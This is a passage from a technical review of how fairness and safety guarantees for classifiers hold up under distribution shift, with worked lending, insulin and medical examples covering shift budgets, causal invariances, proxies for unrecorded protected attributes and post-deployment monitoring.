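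with one term in the sum for each group. Suppose a lender approves 45% of women and 50% of men, and the weights in each group have a variance of 0.04, meaning that they typically differ from 1 by about 0.2. The gap could then grow from 5 to about 25 percentage points. The term is largest when β is one half, so a model that approves nearly everyone or nearly no one is less sensitive to the shift. The formula does not actually need a stable P(Y | X) within each group, since approval rates do not depend on the true labels.

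**Equal opportunity under covariate shift** is harder because the true-positive rate is a ratio whose numerator and denominator both change with the inputs. Chen and colleagues first use a geometric argument to find the range of true-positive rates that each group's budget allows, then take the largest possible gap. If the rate could be between 70% and 85% for women and between 75% and 90% for men, the gap is at most 20 points. The geometric argument doesn't require probabilities to be nonnegative, so it can include impossible distributions and give too wide a range.

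For **label shift**, Chen and colleagues use the stricter definition discussed earlier, so equalized odds and equal opportunity do not change at all. Demographic parity can change, and for two groups the limit is

gap in deployment ≤ gap in training + Σ B · |TPR − FPR|

Here B is the largest change in the share of the group with a positive label, and TPR and FPR are the group's true-positive and false-positive rates. With rates of 90% and 10% and B = 0.05, each group can add up to 4 percentage points to the demographic parity gap. A coin toss would add nothing, because it approves applicants with positive and negative labels at the same rate. Accurate models have a larger difference between TPR and FPR, so their demographic parity is more sensitive to label shift.

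Chen and colleagues compared these limits with real changes in US census data covering about 1.6 million records. They trained models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, with sex as the protected attribute, and evaluated them either in the same state four years later (from 2014 to 2018) or in a different state in the same year. Neither kind of shift satisfied the assumptions exactly. A statistical test suggested that label shift better described the changes over time, while covariate shift better described the differences between states.

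For shifts over time, the label-shift limit for demographic parity was above the real change but of the same order of magnitude. For shifts between states, the limit for equal opportunity was also above the real change and was tighter for more accurate models, while the limit for demographic parity was useful at only some of the approval thresholds that Chen and colleagues tried. Part of the looseness comes from assuming that the groups' approval rates move in opposite directions, when in practice they may rise or fall together.

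These comparisons support using the formulas to estimate how much fairness can change. But Chen and colleagues had data from both sides of each shift, so the comparisons do not show that a developer in 2014 could have set the right budgets.

### Limiting how far cases can move

KL divergence depends only on how often each case occurs, not on how similar the cases are. If an image could not occur in training but can occur after the shift, the divergence is infinite, whether the image differs slightly or completely from the training images. Giguere suggested that users might find the earth mover's distance more natural, for example when the input distribution keeps its shape but its mean shifts. The earth mover's distance is the smallest average distance that cases must move to turn one distribution into the other.

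Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, certify fairness using Wasserstein distances, a family of such distances. Their method is a form of **distributionally robust optimisation**, which evaluates or trains a model on the worst distribution within a chosen set. Their set contains every distribution within a radius r of the data. They treat any change to a person's label or protected attribute as infinitely large, so only the inputs can move.

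The 1,000-applicant shift would fit this assumption if r were large enough, because only the women's and men's job histories changed. But the assumption rules out demographic shift and any change in label frequencies within a group. It also would not suit the insulin requirement without modification. If the dangerous-event indicator replaced the protected attribute, the method would hold the frequency of dangerous lows fixed, which is the quantity the requirement limits.

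To find the worst case in a sample, the method calculates how far each person's record is from the model's decision boundary. It then moves the records that increase unfairness most per unit of distance, until the total distance reaches the limit. Each person in a small group has a larger effect on that group's rate, so moving their record the same distance increases unfairness more. The ε/Q(ξ) problem therefore also arises with distance. If r limits the average distance over the whole population, a group with 1% of the cases can move by an average of up to 100r.

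A stricter version limits how far each case can move. The gap in approval rates can then grow by at most the share of one group just below the boundary plus the share of the other just above it. If these shares are 3% of women and 4% of men, the gap can grow by up to 7 points, whatever the size of either group. Ehyaei and colleagues also give a quick test that divides the share of all people near the boundary by the smaller group's share of the population. They conclude that fairness is significantly harder to certify for small minorities. In this stricter version, that added difficulty comes from the simplification in the test and disappears in the exact formula.

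A developer working from a sample of N records needs a larger radius to allow for sampling error, so Ehyaei and colleagues add a term proportional to 1/√N. Their guarantee covers all models of a given type at once, so the developer does not have to divide the failure probability among candidate models. But the extra term depends on constants that grow with the model's complexity and could be hard to calculate for a large neural network.

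In one experiment, they drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 records from a home-equity credit data set, trained a model on each, and compared the model's measured and worst-case unfairness with its unfairness on the full data set. Measured fairness varied widely across the samples. Because the samples came from that same data set, the experiment tested protection against sampling error, not against a change in the population.

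### Choosing the budget

When harm is yes-or-no, a KL budget within ξ is equivalent to a ceiling on the deployed harm rate. For a model with a 10% harm rate, assuming a budget of 0.05 is the same as assuming the rate will stay below 20.7%. The budget is still useful because the developer can set it once, before training, and apply it to every candidate model. But it gives the same ceiling to any two models with the same harm rate, even if one relies on a feature that is likely to change.

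Taturyan and colleagues also criticise methods without named groups because, if the radius is fixed, more data cannot shrink the part of the bound that covers unrelated changes. They prefer methods that put the uncertainty on the groups. **Group DRO** minimises the worst-case loss over mixtures of known groups, but low loss in every group does not ensure equal approval rates. **SA-DRO** varies the proportions of the sensitive attribute and penalises unfairness, but Taturyan and colleagues point out that a penalty, unlike a hard constraint, gives no numerical guarantee on the fairness gap.

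Past shifts can suggest how large a budget to set. In the Florida data that Biswas and Mukherjee studied, recorded reoffending had a one-year jump for which the KL divergence of the label change alone is 0.20 for white defendants and 0.10 for Black defendants. A budget of 0.05 for each group would have been too small for either. A developer with several years of data could take the largest past divergence and add a margin, but the next shift may exceed that budget too.

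The developer can also report the largest budget for which the model stays safe, without choosing a budget in advance. For a 20% limit on the harm rate, and ignoring sampling error, this budget is 0.044 for a model with a 10% harm rate in training and 0.14 for one with a 5% rate. Chen and colleagues argue that fairness guarantees should come with robustness bounds for the same reason that published measurements come with uncertainties. A user could then compare the reported budget with the size of past shifts and see, for example, that a change as large as the one among white defendants in Florida would exceed 0.14.

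## Which causal assumptions let a safety property carry over to a new setting?

A causal assumption specifies which parts of the process behind the data may change between settings, by any amount, and which parts stay fixed. Whether a safety property carries over then depends on which features the model uses. If two models have the same harm rate but only one relies on a feature that is likely to change, we can use a causal assumption to distinguish them, but not a limit on the size of the shift.

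### Adding the setting to a causal graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, with no loops. Researchers represent a shift by adding an environment variable D, which is 0 for training cases and 1 for deployment cases. An arrow from D to a variable means the variable's distribution given its other direct causes may differ between the settings. If there is no such arrow, that distribution is the same in both.

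*Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, by Singh and colleagues, uses the example of a model that predicts whether a patient has flu (Y) from age group (S), exposure to the virus (R) and body temperature (T). Age and exposure affect the risk of flu, and flu and age affect temperature. Clinics differ in their patients' ages and in how they measure temperature, since some rely on patients' own readings. The arrows are

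S → Y, R → Y, Y → T, S → T, D → S, D → T

A variable U is conditionally independent of D given V, written U ⟂ D | V, if the setting gives no further information about U once V is known. This is the same as Q(U | V) = P(U | V). A rule called d-separation shows which independences a graph implies. For each path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows:

- Conditioning on the middle variable blocks a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C).
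- A collider (A → B ← C) blocks the path by itself, and conditioning on B, or on anything B affects, removes that block.

If every path has a block, the two variables are independent.

In the flu graph, Y ⟂ D | S, R, so patients of the same age and exposure have the same risk of flu at every clinic. Conditioning on age blocks the chain D → S → Y. Temperature is a collider, so the path D → T ← Y is also blocked unless the model uses temperature as an input. If it does, a reading of 38°C is weaker evidence of flu at a clinic where patients use unreliable thermometers at home.

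### The invariance each requirement needs

For demographic parity, the approval rate in group s is an average over that group's inputs:

E[θ(X) | S = s] = Σₓ θ(x) · P(x | S = s)

The model θ is the same in both settings, so a group's approval rate can change only if P(X | S) changes. If X ⟂ D | S, every group keeps its approval rate, so the gap between groups stays the same. Equalized odds compares people with the same label, so P(x | Y = y, S = s) replaces P(x | S = s), and the condition becomes X ⟂ D | Y, S. For a general specification, E[H | ξ] carries over if H is independent of D given ξ.

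| Requirement | H | ξ | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Favourable prediction | S = s, for each group | P(X given S) |
| Equal opportunity | Favourable prediction | Y = 1 and S = s | P(X given Y = 1, S) |
| Equalized odds | Favourable prediction | Y = y and S = s | P(X given Y, S) |
| Limit on the false-positive rate for women | Flagged | Y = 0 and S = female | P(X given Y = 0, S = female) |
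| Limit on lows after a recommended dose | Z | The model recommended a dose | P(Z given that it recommended a dose) |

Here X includes only the features the model uses. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because inputs can change without affecting how many people the model approves.

The insulin requirement does not meet its condition if patients become more active in summer. The path D → activity → Z stays open because we cannot tell how active a patient was from knowing that the model recommended a dose.

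Label shift promises only X ⟂ D | Y. The distribution it holds fixed is a mixture of the groups:

P(X | Y) = Σₛ P(X | Y, S = s) · P(S = s | Y)

P(X | Y) can be stable when P(X | Y, S) is not, and vice versa. Because P(X | Y) is a mixture of the groups' distributions, it can stay the same while those distributions change in opposite directions, as happened with the 1,000 applicants. If P(X | Y, S) is stable but women become a larger share of repayers, P(X | Y) can change.

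The direction of cause and effect also matters. Suppose S affects both X and Y, and D has a single arrow. Applying d-separation shows which requirements must carry over:

| What differs between settings | Y causes X (disease and symptoms) | X causes Y (risk factors and illness) |
|---|---|---|
| Group proportions (D → S) | Both | Both |
| Features, given their direct causes (D → X) | Neither | Neither |
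| Labels, given their direct causes (D → Y) | Equalized odds only | Demographic parity only |

The spread of a disease within each group is an example of the stricter label shift discussed earlier, which leaves error rates unchanged. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that under this kind of shift, some fairness criteria for a fixed classifier stay exactly the same while others can change.

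When X causes Y, the result is reversed. Suppose the lender's model flags 100 of 500 women. Of those flagged, 50 would repay, as would 350 of the other 400, so the false-positive rate is 50/400, or 12.5%. A downturn then hits the industry where many of the unflagged women work, and only 175 of the 400 unflagged women would now repay. The model still flags 100 of the 500, but the false-positive rate rises to 50/225, or 22%. The rate changes because it conditions on Y, which is a collider between D and X in the graph.

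A gap between groups can stay the same across settings and still be large. Liu and colleagues point out that fairness criteria resemble shift assumptions, with the group in place of the environment. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) used this parallel in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* to study six graphs of how groups can differ. Only one guarantees equal error rates for the best possible predictor. In that graph, groups differ only in how often each label occurs, and the predictor must not use group membership. Under the other five, a very accurate model may have unequal error rates before any shift, and the invariances above would preserve that inequality in deployment.

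### Choosing features with stable fairness

Singh and colleagues use a graph supplied by the developer to choose features before training. A feature set V must meet two conditions. The first, Y ⟂ D | V, keeps the relationship between features and label stable. The second is the invariance that the fairness requirement needs, such as V ⟂ D | Y, S for equalized odds. The algorithm ranks all feature sets by error on the training data, takes the best one that meets both conditions, and trains a model on it with a fairness constraint. If no set qualifies, it returns no solution. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so developers with many features have to discard some first.

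In the flu example, age and exposure qualify together, but temperature does not. With variables that qualify, the fairness constraint has the same value in both settings, so the developer can enforce it without deployment data. Singh and colleagues prove that the resulting model has the lowest worst-case error among fair models across all settings that meet the conditions. The proof covers demographic parity and equality of either true-positive or true-negative rates, but not equalized odds, and it also requires some technical assumptions.

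The method has no confidence level δ, so a model that looks fair in the sample may be unfair in the population. A developer could fix this by adding the ordinary held-out test. If g(θ) is the same in both settings, a high-confidence guarantee for training (Property A) also holds for deployment (Property B).

In simulations of the flu example with a large shift, a model using all the features lost accuracy. Dropping temperature preserved accuracy but left the model unfair, and adding the fairness constraint fixed this with little loss of accuracy. When the shift was small, dropping temperature reduced accuracy unnecessarily.

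Singh and colleagues also predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden decline in kidney function, using 24,852 hospital stays. They created two shifts by removing half of the women from the training data and deleting the result of an informative blood test from half of the deployment records. Their graph implied that the model should not use the test.

| Model | Fairness violation | Precision-recall score |
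|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.040 | 0.626 |
| Stable features | 0.037 | 0.651 |
| All features, fairness constraint | 0.019 | 0.620 |
| Stable features, fairness constraint | 0.019 | 0.645 |

The fairness violation is the largest difference between a group's error rate and the overall error rate. The precision-recall score measures predictive performance, with higher scores being better. The paper reports that its method reduced the violation by 47%, but that figure compares the two models that use stable features. A constrained model using every feature was just as fair, so choosing stable features improved prediction but not fairness. The researchers designed the shifts to match their graph, so the experiment could not show whether the graph described real differences between hospitals.

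Many shifts leave no suitable features. The method cannot handle an arrow from D to Y, or in general a shift in a direct cause of Y other than the protected attribute. Singh and colleagues give an example in which a new setting measures a feature wrongly for one group:

X = S + γ · D · S + noise

The predictor X − S has the same average for both groups in training, where D is 0, but in deployment the averages differ by γ. The training data contain no information about γ, so they cannot identify this gap, and no algorithm can control it without further assumptions or data.

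### Two medical models whose fairness did not carry over

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, by Schrouff and colleagues, examined two models, each under a real change of setting. The first identified skin conditions from photographs, age and sex. The researchers trained it on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The second used the first 24 hours of intensive-care records to predict whether a patient would stay more than three days. They trained it on 17,641 patients in a hospital's general units and tested it on 10,442 patients in the same hospital's cardiac units.

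| Gap between groups | Training setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| Skin model: accuracy by age | 1.05 points | 12.86 points |
| Intensive care: accuracy by sex | About 1 point | 2.7 points |
| Intensive care: accuracy by age | About 7 points | About 7 points |
| Intensive care: demographic parity by sex | 0.002 | 0.016 |
| Intensive care: demographic parity by age | 0.050 | 0.066 |

The skin model's accuracy, measured as the share of cases with the right condition among its top three predictions, fell from 89% to 82% for patients under 30 and from 88% to 69% for those aged 65 and over. The evidence from intensive care is weaker. The main text says equalized odds did not carry over, but the appendix reports no significant change in it by age or sex.

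To find out what had changed, Schrouff and colleagues drew a graph for each task and tested for an arrow from D to each variable. For example, age and sex are direct causes of the skin condition in their graph, so a plain comparison of how often each condition occurs could reflect a difference in patients' ages. They trained a classifier to predict the setting from age and sex, and used it to weight the patients so that both settings had the same mix of ages and sexes. They then compared the weighted frequency of each condition. Because photographs have too many dimensions to compare directly, the researchers compared the outputs of a model trained to predict the condition from them. When they tested random samples of the same data against each other, the false-positive rate was between 2% and 8.5%, close to the intended 5%.

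None of the invariances needed for fairness to carry over held in the skin data, because D had arrows to all three variables. Colombian patients were older, three of the 27 condition categories differed in frequency among patients of the same age and sex, and the photographs differed even for the same condition, age and sex.

In intensive care, the tests found changes in age, sex, previous illnesses and treatments, but no significant change in laboratory results or length of stay after accounting for these variables. However, a classifier could identify the type of unit from the same variables 87% of the time, so the groups overlapped little. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that the test for length of stay may have missed a change. They suggest that the reason for admission, which the data did not include, influenced all the other variables.

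The existing remedies each needed an invariance or data that these cases lacked:

- **Correcting for label shift** requires P(X | Y) to be stable, but the photographs had changed.
- **Choosing stable features** left no usable features for intensive care, and the method does not allow the change in labels found in the skin data.
- **Enforcing fairness in training** made matters worse. Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the intensive-care model's predictions until its equalized-odds gap by age was almost zero in the general units. In the cardiac units, the gap rose from 0.05 to 0.16.
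- **Adding more varied data** did not help much. The researchers added cases from skin-cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand to the training data, but an age gap of 11.4 points remained in Colombia.
- **Adapting to each site** requires labelled data from the site and a separate model for each one, and the methods they reviewed for this either had no fairness guarantee or had not been shown to work on data this complex.

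A larger study also found that fairness in training doesn't reliably predict fairness in a new setting. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on data from elsewhere. They looked at 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute. In five, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the correlation was positive but weak. Models whose internal features revealed less about patients' demographics were often the fairest in new settings. Developers can use this to choose between models without a causal graph, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen model will be fair in a new setting.

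### Can developers rely on the graph?

Developers rarely know the true causal graph. Schrouff and colleagues call their own graphs "purely illustrative" and warn against using them in medicine without validation. Several mechanisms also tend to shift together. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tests a method for separating the effects of different annotators from those of different scanners. Even in the experiment on annotators, the method attributed part of the change in performance to scanning, though two to three times as much to annotation. The researchers also had to know how the data were generated to use the method.

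The risky assumptions are the arrows missing from the causal graph, since each missing arrow means that something is assumed not to change. Singh and colleagues therefore advise developers to leave out an arrow only when they have good evidence. If developers keep the doubtful arrows, the algorithm will often return no solution, but this is safer than an unfair model.

Developers can test some of a graph's implications. Apart from the condition for demographic parity, most of these tests need labelled cases from the new setting, which developers could also use to estimate the fairness gap directly. Testing then mainly helps developers identify what to fix. If only the group proportions have changed, reweighting may be enough, but if the photographs have changed, developers may need to standardise the cameras.

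Developers with data from several past settings can test before deployment whether Y is independent of the setting given chosen features. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes such tests. In one, developers fit a single model to all the settings and check whether its average signed error (predicted minus actual Y) differs between them. A stable relationship across five hospitals makes stability at a sixth more plausible, but the sixth may differ in a way that none of the others did.

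Failing to find a change is also weak evidence that nothing has changed. Suppose that, among women who would repay, a model wrongly flags 20 of 200 in training and 30 of 200 in deployment. The difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 11.5. A lender that treated the rate as stable could miss a large increase. Schrouff and colleagues likewise recommend using their tests to find possible problems rather than to certify that a feature is stable.

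Even a large test can be misleading because of how cases enter the data. For example, a lender sees repayments only from people it approved. Pfohl and colleagues show that the best predictor using both the recorded features and the group remains accurate for the whole population if selection depends only on those variables, but its predicted probabilities can be wrong for that population if selection depends on the outcome. They conclude that tests of conditional independence may be invalid under selection bias unless developers state how the selection works.

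Recent methods try to avoid relying on one supplied graph. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) argues that any method built on one fixed invariance will fail under some shifts, so it measures how well the data fit three different invariances and selects among them. But choosing an invariance from past data still requires assuming that it will hold in the next setting.

*On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) learns partial causal graphs from data and uses them to simulate shifted data sets, such as ones in which the label becomes more common. It then searches for shifts under which a practice meant to improve fairness stops working. This can reveal weaknesses without deployment data, but only for shifts that the learned graphs can produce. The simulations would omit any cause missing from the data, such as the reason for admission to intensive care.

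## What can be done when the extra variable is not recorded?

The methods described so far need records of the safety variable Z, at least in training, but often nobody has them. According to *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019), US lenders generally may not collect applicants' race for credit cards, car loans or student loans. Health plans lack data on race for most members, because collecting it is expensive and people fear discrimination.

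A developer may have Z in the training records but not in deployment, may find it only in a separate data set such as a census, or may not have it at all. In each case, the developer has to either accept a range of possible values for g(θ) or make a further assumption about how Z relates to the recorded variables.

### The range of possible values

In the example of 1,000 applicants who would repay, a lender that knows only that 200 are women and that the model flags 100 people can place the women's false-positive rate anywhere from 0% to 50%. More generally, if n of N people belong to a group and the model flags k of the N, the number of group members it flags lies between

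max(0, n + k − N) and min(n, k)

These limits are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. The lower bound is above zero only when the number of people in the group plus the number of flagged applicants exceeds the total number of applicants. If 950 of the applicants were women, at least 50 of those flagged would have to be women, and the rate would be between 5.3% and 10.5%.

If the lender does not know how many women there are, it cannot rule out any flag rate for women. There could be 100 women, all flagged, or 900 women, none flagged.

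Statisticians call this **partial identification**. The data and assumptions may rule out some values without determining a single one. The model is safe if every remaining value is within the limit, and unsafe if every remaining value is above it. Otherwise the lender cannot tell, and more records of the same kind will not help.

Other kinds of information can help. Suppose the lender records occupation, which the model does not use, and knows how many repayers in each occupation are women. It can then apply the formula to each occupation and add up the results.

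| Occupation | Repayers | Women | Flagged in training | Of these, women | Flagged in deployment | Of these, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 180 | 160 | 10 | 0–10 | 70 | 50–70 |
| Office | 220 | 30 | 10 | 0–10 | 20 | 0–20 |
| Building | 600 | 10 | 80 | 0–10 | 10 | 0–10 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 0–30 | 100 | 50–100 |
| False-positive rate for women | | | | 0%–15% | | 25%–50% |

With a limit of 20%, the lender can show, without knowing any applicant's sex, that the model was safe in training and is unsafe in deployment. The true rates, 10% in training and 30% in deployment, lie inside the ranges. The calculation needs the correct number of women in each occupation in both training and deployment.

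A lender that recorded sex in training but not in deployment can instead ask how much the link between sex and the other variables would have to change before the model became unsafe. In training, 20% of the flagged repayers were women. If women still number 200, the model reaches the limit when 40 of the 100 flagged repayers are women. It therefore stays safe as long as women's share of flagged repayers no more than doubles, but in the example that share tripled.

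### When only one setting has the attribute

*Fair Transfer Learning with Missing Protected Attributes* (Coston, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2019) studies companies that enter a new market under covariate shift, when the protected attribute is recorded in only the existing market or only the new one. Its fairness goal is for groups to receive similar average scores, where a score is the predicted probability of a favourable outcome.

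If only the old market has the attribute, one method starts from the ordinary importance weights and changes them as little as possible to give the groups nearly equal weighted shares of favourable labels. A model trained on the reweighted data will tend to score the groups similarly, but the developer cannot check this in the new market. The method also keeps each group's total weight the same as under the ordinary weights. This total matches the group's share of the new market only if P(S | X) is the same in both markets.

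If the attribute is recorded only in the new market, the developer can do better, because computing average scores does not require true labels. A second method measures the gap in average scores on people in the new market. It then repeatedly reweights the old data and retrains the model to reduce both the estimated error and the gap. This would not work for a gap in false-positive rates, because the developer does not know who in the new market would repay.

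Coston and colleagues tested both methods on two datasets. One was US medical spending, with people below the median income as the old market and everyone else as the new one. The other was modelled on mobile-phone loans in East Africa. Moving to a new market sometimes made the scores less fair and sometimes fairer, and both methods improved the fairness measures in either case. However, neither method comes with a confidence level. Equalising groups in the old market also may not be enough, because the difference between groups can reverse in the new one. In the medical data, the difference in outcome rates between white men and Black women was 3.0 percentage points in the old market and −3.4 in the new one.

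When the protected attribute is not recorded, a developer might combine covariate-shift weights with fairness constraints on features related to the attribute. *Fair Classification under Covariate Shift and Missing Protected Attribute* (2022) tried this and found it little better than removing those features.

### When another data set records Z

A **proxy** is a recorded variable that helps predict Z, as occupation helped predict sex in the table. Kallus and colleagues consider an auditor with two data sets. One has decisions, outcomes and proxies, and the other has proxies and the protected attribute. The auditor cannot match individuals across the two data sets.

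They prove that the gap between groups is generally not identified, however large the data sets are. With two groups and two possible decisions, the people who share a proxy value form a two-by-two table. The auditor knows the row and column totals, which leaves one number undetermined. The gap is identified without further assumptions only if nearly every proxy value determines either the group or the outcomes. For approval rates, calculating the limits within each proxy value, as in the occupation table, gives the narrowest range possible without further assumptions. False-positive rates are harder to bound because a census does not record who repays loans. Women in an occupation might repay more or less often than men in it, and the auditor has to allow for both.

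An auditor can get a single estimate by assuming that decisions and outcomes are independent of the group once the proxy is known. Kallus and colleagues consider this unrealistic for proxies as crude as surname and location.

The first case study used 14,903 US mortgage applications from 2011–2012, with the applicants' race hidden and county and income as proxies for it. The ranges for the gaps in approval rates contained the true values, but they were wide and all included zero. Sampling error was small, so a larger sample would not have changed the conclusion.

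The second concerned doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Kallus and colleagues asked how often an algorithm correctly recommended a high dose for patients who needed one. Genetic variants were a much stronger proxy for race, and with these alone the researchers could show that the algorithm was correct less often for Asian patients who needed a high dose than for others who did. When they added current medications, they could also show that it was correct more often for Black patients than for the rest. But when they compared only Black and white patients, they could not tell which group the algorithm favoured.

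They also derive confidence intervals that, in large samples, contain the whole range with a chosen probability. A developer could use the upper end of this interval as U in the held-out test. The resulting algorithm would be quasi-Seldonian because the interval is only approximate in finite samples.

All this assumes that both data sets describe the same population, although Kallus and colleagues note that their main results only need P(Z | proxy) to be the same in both. Even this weaker condition can fail if one of the data sets is an old census.

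### Why an accurate proxy can be wrong about a gap

Auditors often predict each person's group and treat the prediction as fact. The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, estimates the probability of each race from a person's surname and address. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used it in a case against Ally Bank over car loans, which Ally settled for $98 million.

Critics found that such methods exaggerated disparities, and *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Jiahao Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explained why. In its example, a rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group a and 30 from group b, and a poor one has 30 from group a and 70 from group b. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for group a and 30% for group b, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone to the majority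 group of their neighbourhood finds rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

The auditor can instead count each person in the rich neighbourhood as 0.7 of a member of group a and 0.3 of a member of group b. This gives the correct gap here, but only because neighbours have the same chance of approval whatever their group. In a second example, members of group b are 10 points more likely to be approved than their neighbours. The true gap is 10 points, but assigning people to their neighbourhood's majority group gives 46 and the fractional method gives 18. On real mortgage data, assigning each person to a single group usually overstated the gap, and the size of the error depended heavily on how confident the prediction had to be. The fractional method tended to understate the gap.

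Better predictions reduce the possible error but do not remove it. Suppose a proxy based on first names correctly predicts the sex of 950 of the lender's 1,000 repayers. It mistakes 25 women for men and 25 men for women, so its total of 200 women is correct. After the shift, the model flags 60 women. If these include all 25 women mistaken for men, and the model flags none of the 25 men mistaken for women, the lender counts 35 flagged women out of 200 and reports a false-positive rate of 17.5% when the true rate is 30%. This could happen if the name list omits names common among recent immigrants, who are also more likely to have just started a job.

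Errors do less damage if they are unrelated to the model's decisions. Suppose another proxy labels 90% of women and 5% of men as women, among flagged and unflagged repayers alike. It labels 56 of the 100 flagged repayers as women, so their true share q satisfies

0.90 · q + 0.05 · (1 − q) = 0.56

which gives q = 0.60, or 60 women. The same calculation finds 140 women among the unflagged repayers and gives the correct rate of 30%, whereas counting the proxy's labels directly gives 25.5%. Estimating how common a group is, instead of who belongs to it, is known as quantification. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) uses this approach to measure gaps between groups.

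A proxy that worked in training can also fail after a shift. Suppose 3 in 1,000 members of one group have a certain surname, compared with 1 in 1,000 other people. If the group makes up half the population, someone with that surname has a 75% chance of belonging to it. If the group's share falls to 20%, the chance falls to 43%, even though the surname is as common within each group as before. A developer who knows that P(proxy | Z) is stable can correct for this with the equation above. If the proxy is occupation, both P(proxy | Z) and P(Z | proxy) may change, because a hospital's hiring affects both where women work and who works in care. Without some deployment records of Z, the developer cannot check which assumption holds.

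### Training with noisy group labels

Noisy group labels can still help make a model fairer. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) studies a method that randomly changes some of a trained classifier's predictions. The probability of a positive prediction depends on the original prediction and the person's group, and the method chooses these probabilities to equalize true-positive and false-positive rates across the two groups. The group labels used to choose the probabilities contain errors, but the true group labels are available when the classifier is in use.

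Awasthi and colleagues prove that the method does not increase the gap in either rate under two conditions:

- Among people with the same true label and true group, errors in the group labels are independent of the classifier's predictions.
- For each true label, the two groups' rates of mislabelling add up to at most 100%, and neither is 100%.

If the four combinations of group and label are equally common and a random 30% of group labels are wrong, the method still reduces any existing gap. If either condition fails, the method can make the classifier less fair than it was before. The counterexamples include moderate violations of the first condition and minimal violations of the second. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that the first condition is plausible when surnames predict race and income predicts creditworthiness. But surnames may also indicate recent immigration, which can affect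 income within a racial group.

Even under these conditions, the theorem guarantees only that the gap will not grow, not that it will be within a tolerance. It also assumes that the developer knows the relevant probabilities exactly and that nothing shifts. Random errors in group labels also make a model look fairer than it is. If two equally large groups have false-positive rates of 30% and 10%, and 20% of group labels are wrong at random, the measured rates are 26% and 14%. With enough data, the model would pass a held-out test that uses these labels and limits the gap to 15 points, although the true gap is 20.

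### Methods that use no group labels

A developer with no information about Z can try to protect every group above a certain size. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) assume only that each group makes up at least a share α of the population. They train the model by distributionally robust optimisation, minimising the worst expected loss over a set of distributions large enough to contain every such group. In practice, training ignores cases whose loss is below a threshold and gives extra weight to those far above it.

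They tested this on an autocomplete system trained on 366,361 tweets, some in African-American English. When these tweets were a minority, the method raised median satisfaction among people typing in African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who said they would keep using the system rose from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for people typing in standard American English. Training did not require dialect labels, but the researchers needed them to check whether the minority had benefited.

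This approach has an advantage under the shift in the 1,000-applicant example, because whether the model wrongly flags someone depends only on X and Y. A limit that holds for every fifth of the repayers therefore still holds when different people make up that fifth. However, the limit on the overall rate must be much stricter. To guarantee a false-positive rate of at most 20% for any group that makes up 20% of repayers, the model must flag at most 4% of all repayers, because all the mistakes might fall on one group. At the model's actual rate of 10%, the worst case is 50%, the same as the top of the range calculated earlier. The bound of Hashimoto and colleagues is even looser, at 100%, because their set also contains much smaller groups. They acknowledge that the bound can be loose when the loss only records whether a prediction was right or wrong.

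The method does not protect groups smaller than α and, as with group DRO, low loss does not ensure equal approval rates. Hashimoto and colleagues call their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the people it protects may not be those who have historically faced discrimination.

### Monitoring after deployment

Developers often monitor a deployed model by looking for unusual inputs. This could detect a Chinese road sign in front of a car built for Europe, but it would not raise more alarms after the shift among the 1,000 applicants, because the inputs have not changed. Hodge and colleagues call for developers to keep checking during operation that a system meets its safety requirements. Here, that means recording Z for at least some cases.

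Recording the variable for a small random sample can be enough to detect a change. Women make up a fifth of repayers, so the lender would need to learn the sex of about 165 randomly chosen repayers to find 33 women. If it raises an alarm when the model has flagged at least 7 of the 33, it has a 4% chance of a false alarm at the old rate of 10% and a 91% chance of detecting a rise to 30%.

The lender needs even fewer records if it knows that women are still a fifth of repayers. It can then sample only flagged repayers, among whom the share of women has risen from 20% to 60%. If it samples 13 of them and raises an alarm when at least 6 are women, it has a 90% chance of detecting the change, and a 3% chance of a false alarm if the share is still 20%.

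Showing that the rate is above the 20% limit takes more data than showing that it has risen from 10%. The lender would need records for about 160 women to have a 90% chance of showing this when the true rate is 30%. Detecting rare harms also takes larger samples. A clinic would have to follow up about 400 meals to detect a rise in dangerous lows from 1% to 3% of meals with similar reliability. If the lender repeats the test every week, it should make each test stricter, as when an algorithm tests several candidate models.

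People may also decline to answer. US lenders can ask applicants to state their race voluntarily, for compliance checks only, but those who refuse may differ from those who answer. The lender can allow for this by calculating another range that covers every possible set of missing answers. Suppose 900 of 1,000 repayers state their sex, including 180 women, of whom the model flagged 18. Of the 100 who did not answer, it flagged 20. The flag rate for women is highest if those 20 are women and the other 80 are men, which gives 38 out of 200, or 19%, so the model is within the limit whatever the missing answers are.

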